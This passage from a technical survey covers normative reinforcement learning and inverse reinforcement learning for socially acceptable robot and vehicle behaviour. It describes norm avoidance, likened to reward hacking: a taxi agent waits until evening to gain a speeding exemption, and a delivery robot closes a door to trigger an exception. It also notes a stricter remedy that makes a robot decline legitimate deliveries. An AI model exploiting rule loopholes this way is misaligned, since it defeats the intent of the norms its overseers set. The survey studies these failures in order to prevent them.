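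A strict priority can be oversensitive too. If an agent's learned estimates for two actions are −0.998 and −0.999 violations, it discards the second, although the difference is probably noise. Alcaraz therefore proposes a tolerance $\delta$, which keeps every action whose expected violations are within $\delta$ of the best. In one example, three actions have expected violations of 0, 0.2 and 1 and task rewards of 10, 15 and 20. Under the strict rule, the agent chooses the first action, while a tolerance of 0.3 allows the second.

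The tolerance applies separately to each decision, and $Q_V$ covers only future violations. An agent with a tolerance of 1 could therefore commit one avoidable violation now and another at the next step. To limit violations over the whole run, the state would need to include a running count of them.

### Deciding whether an exception applies

In π-NoCCHIO, Alcaraz combines Neufeld's two tables with a program that works out whether an exception applies. Each stakeholder, such as a taxi company or the police, has a set of rules that turn facts about the situation into arguments, and a list of which arguments defeat which others.

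For example, a taxi stops on a city road next to a nearly empty car park. The norm $\mathbf{F}(\text{stop} \mid \text{on road})$ forbids this. The company's argument that the vehicle is a taxi attacks the norm, since taxis may stop briefly for customers. The police's argument that there is a parking space nearby attacks the company's argument. Nothing attacks the police's argument, so the taxi exception fails and the norm applies again. The program then sends the agent a violation signal of −1. If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders can decide between them.

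Alcaraz tested the system on a 10 × 10 grid with norms against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. After 2 million training steps, the strict agent committed no violations and scored 77 in the basic version, where the best possible score without violations was 79. It also adapted when a simulated operator sometimes enforced the speed limit despite an exception. In a fourth version, a short piece of pavement was a shortcut. The strict agent avoided it, while an agent with a tolerance of 1 took it and scored higher but committed one violation.

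These tests show that the pieces work together in a small world. They compared only two versions of the same system, so they don't show whether the arguments work better than a plain list of exceptions.

In the second version of the grid, the taxi received no time penalty until it picked up its passenger, and a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late, which exempted it from the speed limit. The agent learned to wait until evening to collect the passenger so that it could drive fast. It got a perfect result on both of the test's measures, with the highest possible score, 140.5, and no violations.

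### Norm avoidance

Alcaraz calls it norm avoidance when an agent follows the letter of a norm but defeats its purpose, often by bringing about an exception. This resembles reward hacking, except that the agent exploits the norm rather than a faulty reward. People do it too. For example, dog adoptions rose during the COVID-19 lockdowns, partly because dog owners were allowed out for walks.

Neufeld and colleagues give an example using a version of Pac-Man, a video game in which a character eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The norm forbids the agent from eating ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost right next to it to protect itself. This exception is supposed to be a last resort, but eating ghosts also earns points, so the agent has a reason to approach orange ghosts.

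The delivery robot can do the same. Suppose its norm has the exception "unless there is no other way through", and it can close a door across the long route in two steps. If it closes the door and then walks between the speakers, its return is 16 − 2 = 14 and it violates nothing. No penalty weight can prevent this, and neither can ranking violations above the task, because there is no violation.

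Under Alcaraz's definition, an agent avoids a norm only if an exception has defeated the norm and the agent then fails to comply with it. The definition also gives two conditions for innocent behaviour. The first is that something outside the agent caused the exception and no compliant path leads to the goal. The second is that the agent caused the exception on a compliant path to one of its goals and had no compliant path that would have left the norm in force. Alcaraz's explanation treats these as separate excuses, although the definition as worded makes an agent guilty if it fails either one. The explanation seems the better reading, since an exception can hardly be caused both by the agent and by something outside it.

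The remedies need a test of whether the agent is responsible for the norm's defeat. The agent learns a third table, $Q_D$, which estimates whether each action will lead to that defeat. The agent counts as responsible if another action had a better $Q_D$ value than the one it chose. Because a norm can stay defeated for many steps, summing the signal would make an agent on a longer path look more responsible, so the update passes back the worst single value instead.

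The simplest remedy, called Lex, places a new count between violations and reward:

$$Q_V \succ Q_{C\dagger} \succ Q_R$$

Here $Q_{C\dagger}$ covers failures to comply with norms whose defeat the agent itself caused. For the robot, the counts are:

| Plan | Violations | Non-compliance after causing the exception | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Close the door, then short route | 0 | 1 | 14 |
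| Long route | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With only the first and last columns, the robot closes the door, but it takes the long route when the middle column is added. If a cleaner had closed the door, the robot would not be responsible and could use the short route.

But Lex can be too strict. If the robot has to close the door for a second job and then has a parcel to deliver, Lex treats the robot as responsible for the exception, so the robot declines the delivery. Lex can also be more lenient than the definition. During a fire alarm, it lets the robot cross even if the long route is open, because the robot didn't cause the alarm. A second remedy, Lex-C, adds two counts, one for all failures to comply and one for goals reached.

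Alcaraz's test environments vary who causes the exception, whether a fully compliant path exists, and whether a second goal forces the agent to cause the exception. These are the right cases to separate, but Alcaraz describes the solution as only partial. A designer could instead write the exception more carefully, for instance "unless somebody else has blocked the other way". That would work for this door, though Alcaraz doubts designers can foresee every loophole.

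### Norm terms in traffic

Yang, Liu and colleagues tested less explicit norms in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (July 2026). They had 96 people play a game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle meet at a crossing. Each player starts with 50 points, loses some for changing speed and gains 50 for crossing first. A collision wipes out both scores and deducts 100 points from the vehicle and 150 from the pedestrian.

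Yang and colleagues identified three principles of good coordination from 3,456 games between people. The outcome should become predictable early, one player should yield while the other goes, and both should recognise who has the advantage. The researchers then trained two reinforcement learning agents, one on the task alone and one with three extra terms in its reward. One term penalises continued uncertainty about the outcome, and another rewards gains in the players' combined expected score.

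The remaining term uses social value orientation, an angle from 0° for a selfish player to 90° for an altruistic one. If one player yields and the other goes, their angles sum to about 90°, and the term penalizes the agent in proportion to how far the actual sum is from 90°.

By the end of training, the estimated probability of a collision was about 0.05 for the agent with norm terms and 0.15 for the agent without them. The angles added up to about 90° for the first agent and 75° for the second. The agent with norm terms also had the highest individual and combined scores in a tournament of ten policies. The tournament is better evidence, because the other two measures were part of that agent's reward.

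The comparison doesn't isolate the norm terms. The agent trained on the task alone had a small penalty for collision risk, and the agent trained with the norm terms had one twice as large. At a collision probability of 0.15, the doubling subtracts an extra 0.00225 points per decision, while the angle term at 75° subtracts 0.0033. Some of the improvement may therefore come from an ordinary safety penalty. The reinforcement learning agents also played only against other programs. Yang and colleagues did test the principles with people, but in agents that imitated a language model prompted with those principles.

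### When conduct counts as moral, and whose norms count

An agent can follow its encoded norms perfectly without behaving morally, because the norms may be bad. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) sets out what a designer needs before calling an agent's conduct moral. The designer first needs a separate reward function for morality, because morality is a separate domain from self-interest and can conflict with it. An action is then morally right if it belongs to a policy that is best by that function. Neufeld's separate table has roughly this structure, if its norms are moral ones.

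Knoks and Slavkovik also favour systems that can explain an overall verdict by the reasons for and against it. A moral reward of −3 doesn't distinguish a broken promise from a bruised foot, and they doubt that reasons are just numbers that one can always add up. The arguments in π-NoCCHIO explain more than such a reward does, since they can show that the taxi was wrong to stop because there was a parking space nearby.

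Neither requirement guarantees that the moral reward function is correct. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss an early paper by Abel and colleagues in which an agent doesn't know whether baking people a cake or killing them is ethical. In one of the possible states, killing three people earns 3 points. Killing them is then the morally best action by the model's own standard.

Somebody has to choose the norms, and who that is depends on the method. In Rodriguez-Soto's method it is whoever writes the ethical reward, and in Wu and Lin's it is the majority in the data. π-NoCCHIO can represent many parties, but the designer decides which ones and how they rank. The taxi tests included the company and the police, but nobody represented the pedestrians. Alcaraz also suggests removing the stakeholders' rules from the finished system to protect the stakeholders' privacy, and reconnecting the rules if there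 is an accident. People on the street could not then check which exceptions the company had obtained.

Norms taken from behaviour also depend on somebody's choices. In the crossing game, the vehicle tended to go first even when the starting positions and speeds were balanced. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the collision penalties, which were higher for pedestrians. They treat respect for such advantages as part of good coordination. A city that wants cars to give way to pedestrians would have to reject that norm, even if it accurately predicts what people do.

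## Learning a reward function from demonstrations

The building manager may not know how many extra steps a robot should take to avoid interrupting a conversation. But people carry parcels through the same corridors every day, and they choose between interrupting a conversation and taking a longer route around it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can infer the size of the penalty for interrupting from records of these choices.

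A designer could also have the robot record what people did in each state and do the same. This works only in recorded situations. If building work stretches the long route from 8 steps to 30, the old records don't show what people would do now, but a robot with a step cost and a penalty can still compare the two routes. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that even a small change, such as noisier transitions, will probably make a copied policy unusable, while the reward function still applies. An inferred reward that only reproduces the recorded behaviour would not have this advantage.

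### Rewards that make the observed behaviour optimal

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell started with the easiest case, where the learner knows the transition probabilities and the expert's whole policy. Let $a_1$ be the expert's action in every state, $R$ the vector of rewards for all states, and $P_a$ the transition matrix under action $a$. The value of following the expert satisfies $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1}V$, so $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$.

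The reward here depends only on the present state, so the actions in a state differ only in where they lead. It follows from the Bellman equation, as Songhwai Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* show, that $a_1$ is optimal exactly when $P_{a_1}V \ge P_aV$ in every state and for every other action $a$. Substituting for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition:

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \succeq 0$$

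Suppose a robot can move to or stay in either of two cells, one quiet and one between two speakers, and the expert always chooses the quiet cell. The matrix condition then reduces to $R_{\text{quiet}} \ge R_{\text{speakers}}$. A penalty of 1 point for the cell between the speakers satisfies this, as does a penalty of 1,000 points or a reward of zero in both cells.

To choose among these rewards, Ng and Russell suggested making the expert's action beat the next best one by as much as possible. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they also put a limit on the size of any reward and subtracted $\lambda$ times the total size of all rewards, to favour simple answers. Linear programming solves the resulting problem efficiently. For the two cells, with a discount factor of 0.9, the quantity to maximise is

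$$1.8\,(R_{\text{quiet}} - R_{\text{speakers}}) - \lambda\,(|R_{\text{quiet}}| + |R_{\text{speakers}}|)$$

If $\lambda$ is below 1.8, the quiet cell gets the largest reward allowed and the other cell gets the largest penalty allowed. If $\lambda$ is above 1.8, both get zero. So the demonstrations determine which cell is worse but not by how much, which depends on the limit the designer set.

### Matching the expert's features

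Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to perform as well as the expert without knowing the expert's reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $w \cdot \phi(s)$. A policy's expected return is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\right]$$

lists its feature expectations, such as the average number of crossings per delivery. If $\mu_E$ are the expert's feature expectations and the weights have length at most 1, then

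$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \le \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\rVert \le \lVert\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\rVert$$

A robot whose features match the expert's to within $\epsilon$ therefore earns a return within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, whatever the true weights are.

In the simpler of the two algorithms, the weights are the expert's feature expectations minus those of the closest mixture of policies found so far. The program trains an optimal policy for these weights, adds it to the mixture and repeats until the two sets of feature expectations are close. The trained robot picks one policy from the mixture at random at the start of each run.

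Suppose people who deliver parcels go around the speakers 9 times in 10. They average 0.1 crossings and 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6 steps. The algorithm might start with a robot that always takes the short route, with 1 crossing and 4 steps. People average 0.9 fewer crossings and 3.6 more steps than this robot, so the first guess at the reward takes away 0.9 points for each crossing and *gives* 3.6 points for each step. The best policy for this reward is the long route. Taking the long route 9 times in 10 and the short route otherwise matches people's averages exactly, so the algorithm stops.

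The robot now does as well as people under any weighting of steps and crossings. But the only reward function the algorithm tried rewards the robot for walking, and in a building with an even longer loop, a robot trained on it would take the loop. Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantee covers performance and that the algorithm may never recover the true reward.

They also bound the number of demonstrations needed. With $k$ features and a permitted failure probability of $\delta$, it suffices to have

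$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

For two features, a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 1 point and 95% confidence, this comes to about 1,750 recorded runs in the worst case. On a grid of 128 × 128 cells, the algorithm came close to the expert with a few recorded runs, far fewer than three copying methods needed. One of these methods repeated the expert's action in states where it had seen the expert act and moved at random everywhere else.

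One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles in a simulator, for two minutes each. The learned reward gave collisions a weight of −0.077 after the "nice" style, which avoided collisions, and +0.234 after the "nasty" style, which hit as many cars as possible. The trained policies reproduced both styles. The method therefore learns dangerous driving as readily as careful driving, so its safety depends on the demonstrator.

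### A probability for every reward

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the search for a single reward and calculated how probable each reward is. They assume that people usually choose better actions but sometimes make mistakes:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a;R)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a';R)}}$$

Here $Q^*$ is the best return available after action $a$ if the reward is $R$, and $\alpha$ measures how consistent people are. At $\alpha = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\alpha$ grows they almost always take the best action. Bayes' theorem then combines the recorded choices with a prior, which says how probable each reward was before anyone looked at the data:

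$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \propto P(R)\prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

Suppose the manager thinks the penalty for crossing is equally likely to be 2 or 6 points, and that $\alpha = 1$. People go around with probability 0.12 if the penalty is 2 and 0.88 if it is 6. Seeing one person go around therefore makes the larger penalty 7.4 times as likely as the smaller one. If the next person crosses, the odds return to even.

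The prior can encode the assumption that most states have little or no reward, or that a few goal states have a large one. Ng and Russell's preference for small rewards was already, in effect, a prior. Ramachandran and Amir prove that if the expert is optimal and the learner knows the expert's whole policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which favours values near zero.

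Ramachandran and Amir recommend using the average of the distribution over rewards rather than its highest point, because the distribution often has several peaks. They also prove that the optimal policy for the average reward has the lowest expected loss. Estimating this average requires sampling many rewards while keeping track of the optimal policy for each. Gleave and Toyer (2022) note in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the method is hard to scale and that researchers had demonstrated it only in fairly simple environments.

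### Maximum entropy

Many patterns of behaviour can have the same average features. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the pattern with the highest entropy, so that it includes no preference between routes beyond what the features require. In a world without randomness, let $P(\zeta)$ be the probability of route $\zeta$, $f_\zeta$ its total features and $\tilde f$ people's average features. The problem is to maximise $-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\ln P(\zeta)$ while keeping $\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)f_\zeta = \tilde f$ and $\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) = 1$. With multipliers $\theta$ and $\nu$ for the two conditions, the combined objective is

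$$-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\ln P(\zeta) + \theta\cdot\Big(\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)f_\zeta - \tilde f\Big) + \nu\Big(\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) - 1\Big)$$

Setting the derivative for each $P(\zeta)$ to zero gives $-\ln P(\zeta) - 1 + \theta\cdot f_\zeta + \nu = 0$, and therefore

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_\zeta e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}$$

The multipliers are reward weights, since $\theta\cdot f_\zeta$ is the return of route $\zeta$. Two routes with the same return are equally likely, and each additional point of return makes a route $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely.

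The learner picks the weights that make the recorded routes most probable. Their average log-probability is $L(\theta) = \theta\cdot\tilde f - \ln Z(\theta)$. The derivative of $\ln Z$ is the model's own average of the features, so

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\,f_\zeta$$

Each update compares people's features with the model's. If the model crosses between speakers more often than people do, the update raises the penalty for crossing. $L$ has no separate local peaks where gradient ascent could get stuck. At the maximum, the model's features match people's, which is the condition for Abbeel and Ng's guarantee.

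A road network has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the destination, summing the exponentiated returns of all the routes that can follow each action. These sums give the probability of each action, and a forward pass from the start then uses those probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state.

The maximum entropy model assigns probabilities to whole routes, so it also avoids a distortion in models that work action by action, such as the Bayesian one above. Suppose three routes have equal returns and two of them share their first turn. An action-by-action model gives 50% to the separate route and 25% to each of the others, while the maximum entropy model gives a third to each. The practical gain was small on 7,403 taxi trips in Pittsburgh, where the maximum entropy model's most likely route covered 78.8% of the distance drivers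 took, compared with 77.7% for the best action-by-action version.

### The size of the inferred penalty

In the robot's building, the designer already knows the points for steps and deliveries, so only the penalty $p$ for crossing is missing. The long route returns 12 and the short one $16 - p$, so

$$\frac{P(\text{long})}{P(\text{short})} = \frac{e^{12}}{e^{16-p}} = e^{p-4}$$

If people go around 9 times in 10, the odds of going around are 9 to 1, so $p - 4 = \ln 9$ and the penalty $p$ is about 6.2. Gradient ascent gives the same penalty. At $p = 0$ the model predicts crossing 98% of the time and people cross 10% of the time, so the first update raises the penalty by 0.88 times the step size. The updates stop at 6.2, where the model also predicts crossing 10% of the time.

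A robot that maximises this reward always goes around, because 12 is more than 9.8. It follows the norm more strictly than the people it learned from, because the model treats their occasional crossings as mistakes. In another building, it will accept a detour of up to 6 extra steps but cut through if the detour is 7.

The answer depends heavily on the designer's assumptions:

| What people did | Assumed consistency | Prior for the penalty | Inferred penalty |
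|---|---|---|---|
| Went around 9 times in 10 | $\alpha = 1$ | None | 6.2 |
| Went around 9 times in 10 | Half as consistent | None | 8.4 |
| Went around 9 times in 10 | Twice as consistent | None | 5.1 |
| Went around 10 times in 10 | $\alpha = 1$ | None | No finite value |
| Went around 10 times in 10 | $\alpha = 1$ | Averages 5 points | 7.9 |
| Went around 10 times in 10 | $\alpha = 1$ | Averages 50 points | 10.2 |

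If people are half as consistent, the log-odds are half the difference in return, so the penalty has to be $4 + 2\ln 9$, or about 8.4, to explain the same behaviour. If people were perfectly consistent, the penalty would have to be exactly 4, because they would choose both routes only if the routes were equally good.

When nobody crosses, raising the penalty always improves the fit, so there is no best value without a prior. The table uses a prior that makes larger penalties exponentially less likely. If the prior mean is 5 points, the most probable penalty is 7.9, at which the expected number of crossings in ten trips is 0.2. The posterior mean is higher, about 11.5, because ten deliveries without a crossing don't rule out a very large penalty.

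### When outcomes are uncertain

The route formula holds only if the outcome of each action is certain. For uncertain outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that multiplies each route's weight by its transition probabilities, but Gleave and Toyer explain that this treats people as risk-seeking. In the earlier case, the penalty applies only to the 1% of crossings that run over a foot. A crossing without an accident has a weight of $0.99\,e^{16}$ however large the penalty is, and the long route has a weight of $e^{12}$. The model therefore predicts that people cross at least 98% of the time even if the penalty is a million points, so no penalty can explain people who usually take the long route.

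Ziebart's later method, maximum causal entropy, counts only the randomness in people's choices and leaves out the randomness in what happens next. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[-\sum_t \gamma^t \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

while matching people's features. Setting the derivative for each action probability to zero again gives an exponential form, which Gleave and Toyer write as

$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}, \qquad V(s) = \ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \theta\cdot\phi(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

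These are the Bellman equations with a soft maximum in place of the ordinary one. The expectation over $s'$ now includes accidents in proportion to their probability. At the fork, crossing has an expected return of $16 - 0.01p$. If people go around 9 times in 10, then $0.01p - 4 = \ln 9$, which gives a penalty $p$ of about 620 points for running over a foot.

The gradient is still people's expected features minus the model's. A neural network can replace the weighted sum, and the gradient of the network's reward then replaces the features. Gleave and Toyer note that the feature-matching argument no longer applies in this case, although the method seems to work well in practice.

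### Adversarial methods for large problems

Each gradient step requires solving the whole decision problem again for the current reward, which is impractical for, say, a simulated robot with many joints. Adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), trains a policy and a reward side by side. A classifier called the discriminator receives steps from people and steps from the current policy, and estimates the probability that each step came from people. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives its form as

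$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

where $g$ is the learned reward and $h$ is a learned potential. The policy trains on $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$, which equals $f - \ln\pi$, so it gets reward for a high $f$ and for keeping its choices varied.

Suppose people take the long route 90% of the time and the current policy takes it 50% of the time. The best possible discriminator outputs 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64, for the long route and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, for the short route. It produces these values when $e^f$ is 0.9 and 0.1, so the two values of $f$ differ by $\ln 9$, as in the calculation of the penalty. The policy then shifts towards the long route until it matches people's choices and the discriminator does no better than chance.

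The value of $f$ at the fork reflects the rest of the trip, including the interruption a few steps later. The potential $h$ can absorb this later value, leaving $g$ with the reward for the present step. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states that the method recovers the true reward up to a constant if that reward depends only on the state and the designer restricts $g$ to states. The robot's penalty depends only on the state because it belongs to a particular cell. A norm against hurrying past people might not, unless the state includes the robot's speed.

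The constant is harmless in a task that never ends, because every policy collects it equally. But the robot's runs end at delivery. If the learned reward were 1 point too low at every step, the short route would return 5.8 and the long route 4, so the robot would walk between the speakers even with the correct penalty of 6.2.

Fu and colleagues found that adversarial IRL imitated experts about as well as generative adversarial imitation learning, a related method that doesn't recover a reusable reward. Adversarial IRL did far better than that method when they changed the environment's dynamics and trained a new policy on the learned reward. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also retrained policies after changes to the agent or its environment, without new demonstrations. These results give the best support for learning a reward instead of copying, but they come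 from simulated control tasks in which the goal stayed the same.

Later work has looked more closely at what transfers. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reviews several newer methods. One adjusts the reward until a policy trained on it matches the demonstrations, instead of making reward highest around the demonstrations. Another learns a cost from noisy demonstrations using a black-box model of the dynamics. The paper also examines how well the learned rewards work with different reinforcement learning algorithms, which matters because a designer may not retrain with the algorithm that produced the reward. In *Offline Inverse RL* (2024), Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli estimate the whole set of rewards that fit a fixed collection of demonstrations and leave the choice among them until later.

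### The designer's choices and their symptoms

Someone still has to choose the features, and leaving one out can distort the values inferred for the others. Suppose the long route passes a coffee machine, and 60% of people take it even when nobody is talking. Without a feature for coffee, the model attributes the whole preference to the conversation and infers a penalty of 6.2. With a coffee feature, people's choices in the empty corridor imply that the coffee is worth $4 + \ln 1.5$, or about 4.4 points, and the penalty for crossing falls to 1.8. A robot has no use for coffee, so with this penalty it should take the short route. The designer can detect the missing feature by testing the model in the empty corridor, where it predicts that only 2% of people take the long route, not the observed 60%. Abbeel and Ng show that when features are missing, their algorithm's loss is at most proportional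 to the largest resulting error in any state's reward.

The choice of demonstrators can be just as misleading. If nine members of staff never cross and one courier always does, people still avoid crossing 9 times in 10 on average, but a penalty of 6.2 describes nobody's behaviour. Repeated records of the same people would reveal this, because the model predicts that over ten deliveries each, about 35% of people never cross and practically nobody crosses every time. The designer then has to decide whether the courier's behaviour belongs in the data. Demonstrators with the wrong aims are easier to spot if the reward has readable features, because a hazard will have a positive weight, as collisions did for the nasty driver.

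To check the assumed consistency, the designer can record people at a fork where the detour is 8 extra steps instead of 4. A penalty of 6.2 with the standard consistency and a penalty of 8.4 with half that consistency fit the original fork equally well, so only a different layout can distinguish them. At the new fork, the first model predicts that 14% of people will go around, and the second predicts 55%. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show more generally, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, that demonstrations from sufficiently different environments can resolve much of the ambiguity about a reward.

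A prior has too much influence if replacing it with another reasonable prior changes the robot's behaviour. After ten polite deliveries, the two priors in the table give penalties of 7.9 and 10.2. Both robots take the 4-step detour, but only the one with the higher penalty takes a detour of 8 or 9 steps. More deliveries at the same fork would help little if everybody kept going around. A few deliveries at a longer detour, where some people cross instead, would show roughly how long a detour people will accept.

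Comparing a learned penalty with the true one can be a poor way to measure the error. If the true penalty is 8, a learned penalty of 6.2 is off by 1.8 but leads to the same route at the original fork. An error of only 0.2, from a true penalty of 4.1 to a learned one of 3.9, changes the route and sends the robot between the speakers. Arora and Doshi therefore recommend comparing the returns of the expert's policy and the learned policy, both measured with the true reward. The difference is zero in the first case and 0.1 points in the second. Researchers can calculate this difference in a simulator, where they know the true reward, but not from records of people in a real office.

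## Learning norms of walking, driving and sharing from people

Researchers who apply IRL to social conduct don't know the true reward, so they have to measure something else, such as how closely the robot's path matches a person's, how often it comes too near somebody, or whether it reaches its goal. A robot can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another.

### Robots among pedestrians

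The early studies involved few people. In 2016, Henrik Kretzschmar and colleagues used a maximum entropy model of the paths of everyone in a space, including the robot. The model treated passing someone on the left and passing on the right as separate classes of path. According to *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baghi and Dudek, 2021), this line of work included tests with a real robot in an overtaking scenario, four pedestrians in an enclosed space, and a dataset of three to five pedestrians. These methods do not scale to a few dozen people.

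Also in 2016, Beomjoon Kim and Joelle Pineau used Bayesian IRL on a robotic wheelchair. They learned a weighted sum of features from a camera that records colour and depth, and used it to plan paths through crowds. In 2014, Dizan Vasquez, Billy Okal and Kai Arras had compared algorithms and features and found that learned reward weights beat hand-tuned ones in crowds. Some of their features described how nearby pedestrians were moving.

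Baghi and Dudek used data from many more people, training an agent on overhead recordings of 365 pedestrians on a university campus. They tested it on 341 pedestrians from a second campus recording and 443 from a quieter pavement. In each test, the agent replaced one pedestrian and had to reach that person's destination. Its features described the direction of the goal and the risk of colliding with people nearby, using circles of 0.65 and 1 metre around the agent. They reused the agent's past experience to update the reward, which cut training time to 7.2 hours, compared with 28.4 for an earlier deep IRL method.

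The agent stayed closer to the replaced person's path than the earlier method did, and reached the goal without a collision more often. It also came within 0.5 metres of somebody, or between 0.5 and 1.2 metres, less often than the people it replaced. Baghi and Dudek suggest that this is because friends walk close together, while the agent always walks alone. They did not ask pedestrians whether they felt more comfortable.

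The agent also outperformed one trained on a hand-written reward, but that reward was a weak baseline. It gave 1 point for arriving, −1 for a collision and 0.1 for every metre of progress. Its penalty for closeness applied only within 0.4 metres and never exceeded 0.004 points per time step, whereas an agent heading for the goal at full speed gained 0.006, so it could brush past people and still come out ahead. The penalty also did not cover most of the distances counted in the test. An agent trained on a better hand-written reward might have done much better.

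The pedestrians in these tests followed their recorded paths whatever the agent did, so they couldn't step aside for it. Baghi and Dudek had also removed recordings with collisions, a sensible way to keep the agent from copying bad habits. Collisions are easy to find in recorded positions, but rudeness is harder to filter out because somebody first has to decide what counts as rude.

### Giving way at a door

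*Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kathuria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot and a simulated person approaching a narrow doorway from opposite sides. The person never gives way, so the robot has to respond. A neural network receives an overhead image of the room, the recent paths of both, the person's speed and heading, and the robot's goal. It produces a map of rewards, which a planner turns into a path. The designer doesn't have to decide in advance which features of the room matter.

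Kathuria and colleagues had only 15 demonstration data points from people, covering seven combinations of starting point and goal. They added paths from six nearby starting points for each demonstration, and marked where the demonstrator had stopped for more than 3 seconds. The added paths made the reward map patchy, and the robot could get stuck on a small local peak, so the researchers penalised sharp differences in reward between neighbouring cells.

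They tested the robot on 13 new combinations of positions in the same room, with five runs each. A standard collision-avoidance program got stuck facing the person in 10 of the 13. Adding a rule that sent the robot back to its starting point after 10 seconds without progress raised the program's success rate to about 82%, the same as IRL without smoothing. With smoothing, IRL succeeded about 92% of the time.

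The person never gives way, so the robot has to yield to reach its goal. Its success therefore doesn't show that it would yield to somebody it could push aside. How long it delays the person is a better measure of courtesy. Where the two would otherwise have got stuck, the rule-based robot delayed the person by about 20 seconds more than the IRL robots did, partly because its starting point could be in the way. Kathuria and colleagues say that their method relies heavily on good demonstrations, and that "good" is hard to define.

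### Drivers who disagree

In 2018, Liting Sun and colleagues measured a car's discourtesy as how much its behaviour reduces another driver's reward. Including a courtesy term helped explain recorded human driving. The following year, Wilko Schwarting and colleagues estimated drivers' social value orientation, an angle that represents how selfish or altruistic they are, and used it to improve predictions of their paths.

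Suppose a driver's reward is her own gain times $\cos\alpha$ plus the other driver's gain times $\sin\alpha$. If she gives up 2 seconds to save the other driver 5, then $5\sin\alpha > 2\cos\alpha$, so $\alpha$ is more than about 22°. If she refuses, $\alpha$ is probably less. These estimates help a car predict what she will do, but they don't determine how considerate the car should be.

The problem becomes harder when a designer trains one car on many drivers. In *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Koev (2026) trained an agent on equal numbers of demonstrations from simulated selfish, balanced and altruistic drivers. The agent used IQ-Learn, an IRL method that learns action values and calculates the reward from them. On a small grid with a road junction, it learned to stop before the junction and never cross, even when no traffic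 was coming.

Koev's remedy lets the designer choose the angle. The training loss gets an extra term that pulls the learned reward $r$ towards a chosen mixture:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(r - \lambda(\cos\alpha\, R_{\text{own}} + \sin\alpha\, R_{\text{social}})\big)^2\right]$$

$R_{\text{own}}$ covers the car's progress, speed, collisions and arrival. $R_{\text{social}}$ goes up when the car slows near the junction to let others through, and down when it makes them brake. All the demonstrations still contribute to the rest of the loss, so the car can learn to drive from people whose manners the designer doesn't want it to copy. The table shows results from a more realistic junction simulator. The last column is calculated from the others.

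| Driver | Collided | Arrived | Ran out of time | Collisions per arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish demonstrator (0°) | 29% | 70% | 1% | 0.41 |
| Balanced demonstrator (45°) | 25% | 54% | 21% | 0.46 |
| Altruistic demonstrator (90°) | 29% | 0% | 71% | No arrivals |
| IQ-Learn without a target | 18% | 24% | 58% | 0.76 |
| IQ-Learn, target 0° | 29% | 55% | 16% | 0.53 |
| IQ-Learn, target 45° | 23% | 46% | 32% | 0.50 |
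| IQ-Learn, target 90° | 11% | 1% | 88% | 11 |

The target clearly changed how the car drove, but the car with the altruistic target had few collisions mainly because it spent most of its time standing still. Koev argues that the 45° car collided less often than the balanced demonstrator because it had picked up caution from the altruistic demonstrators. The difference is only 2 percentage points, about the size of the variation between training runs. The 45° car also arrived less often and had slightly more collisions per arrival.

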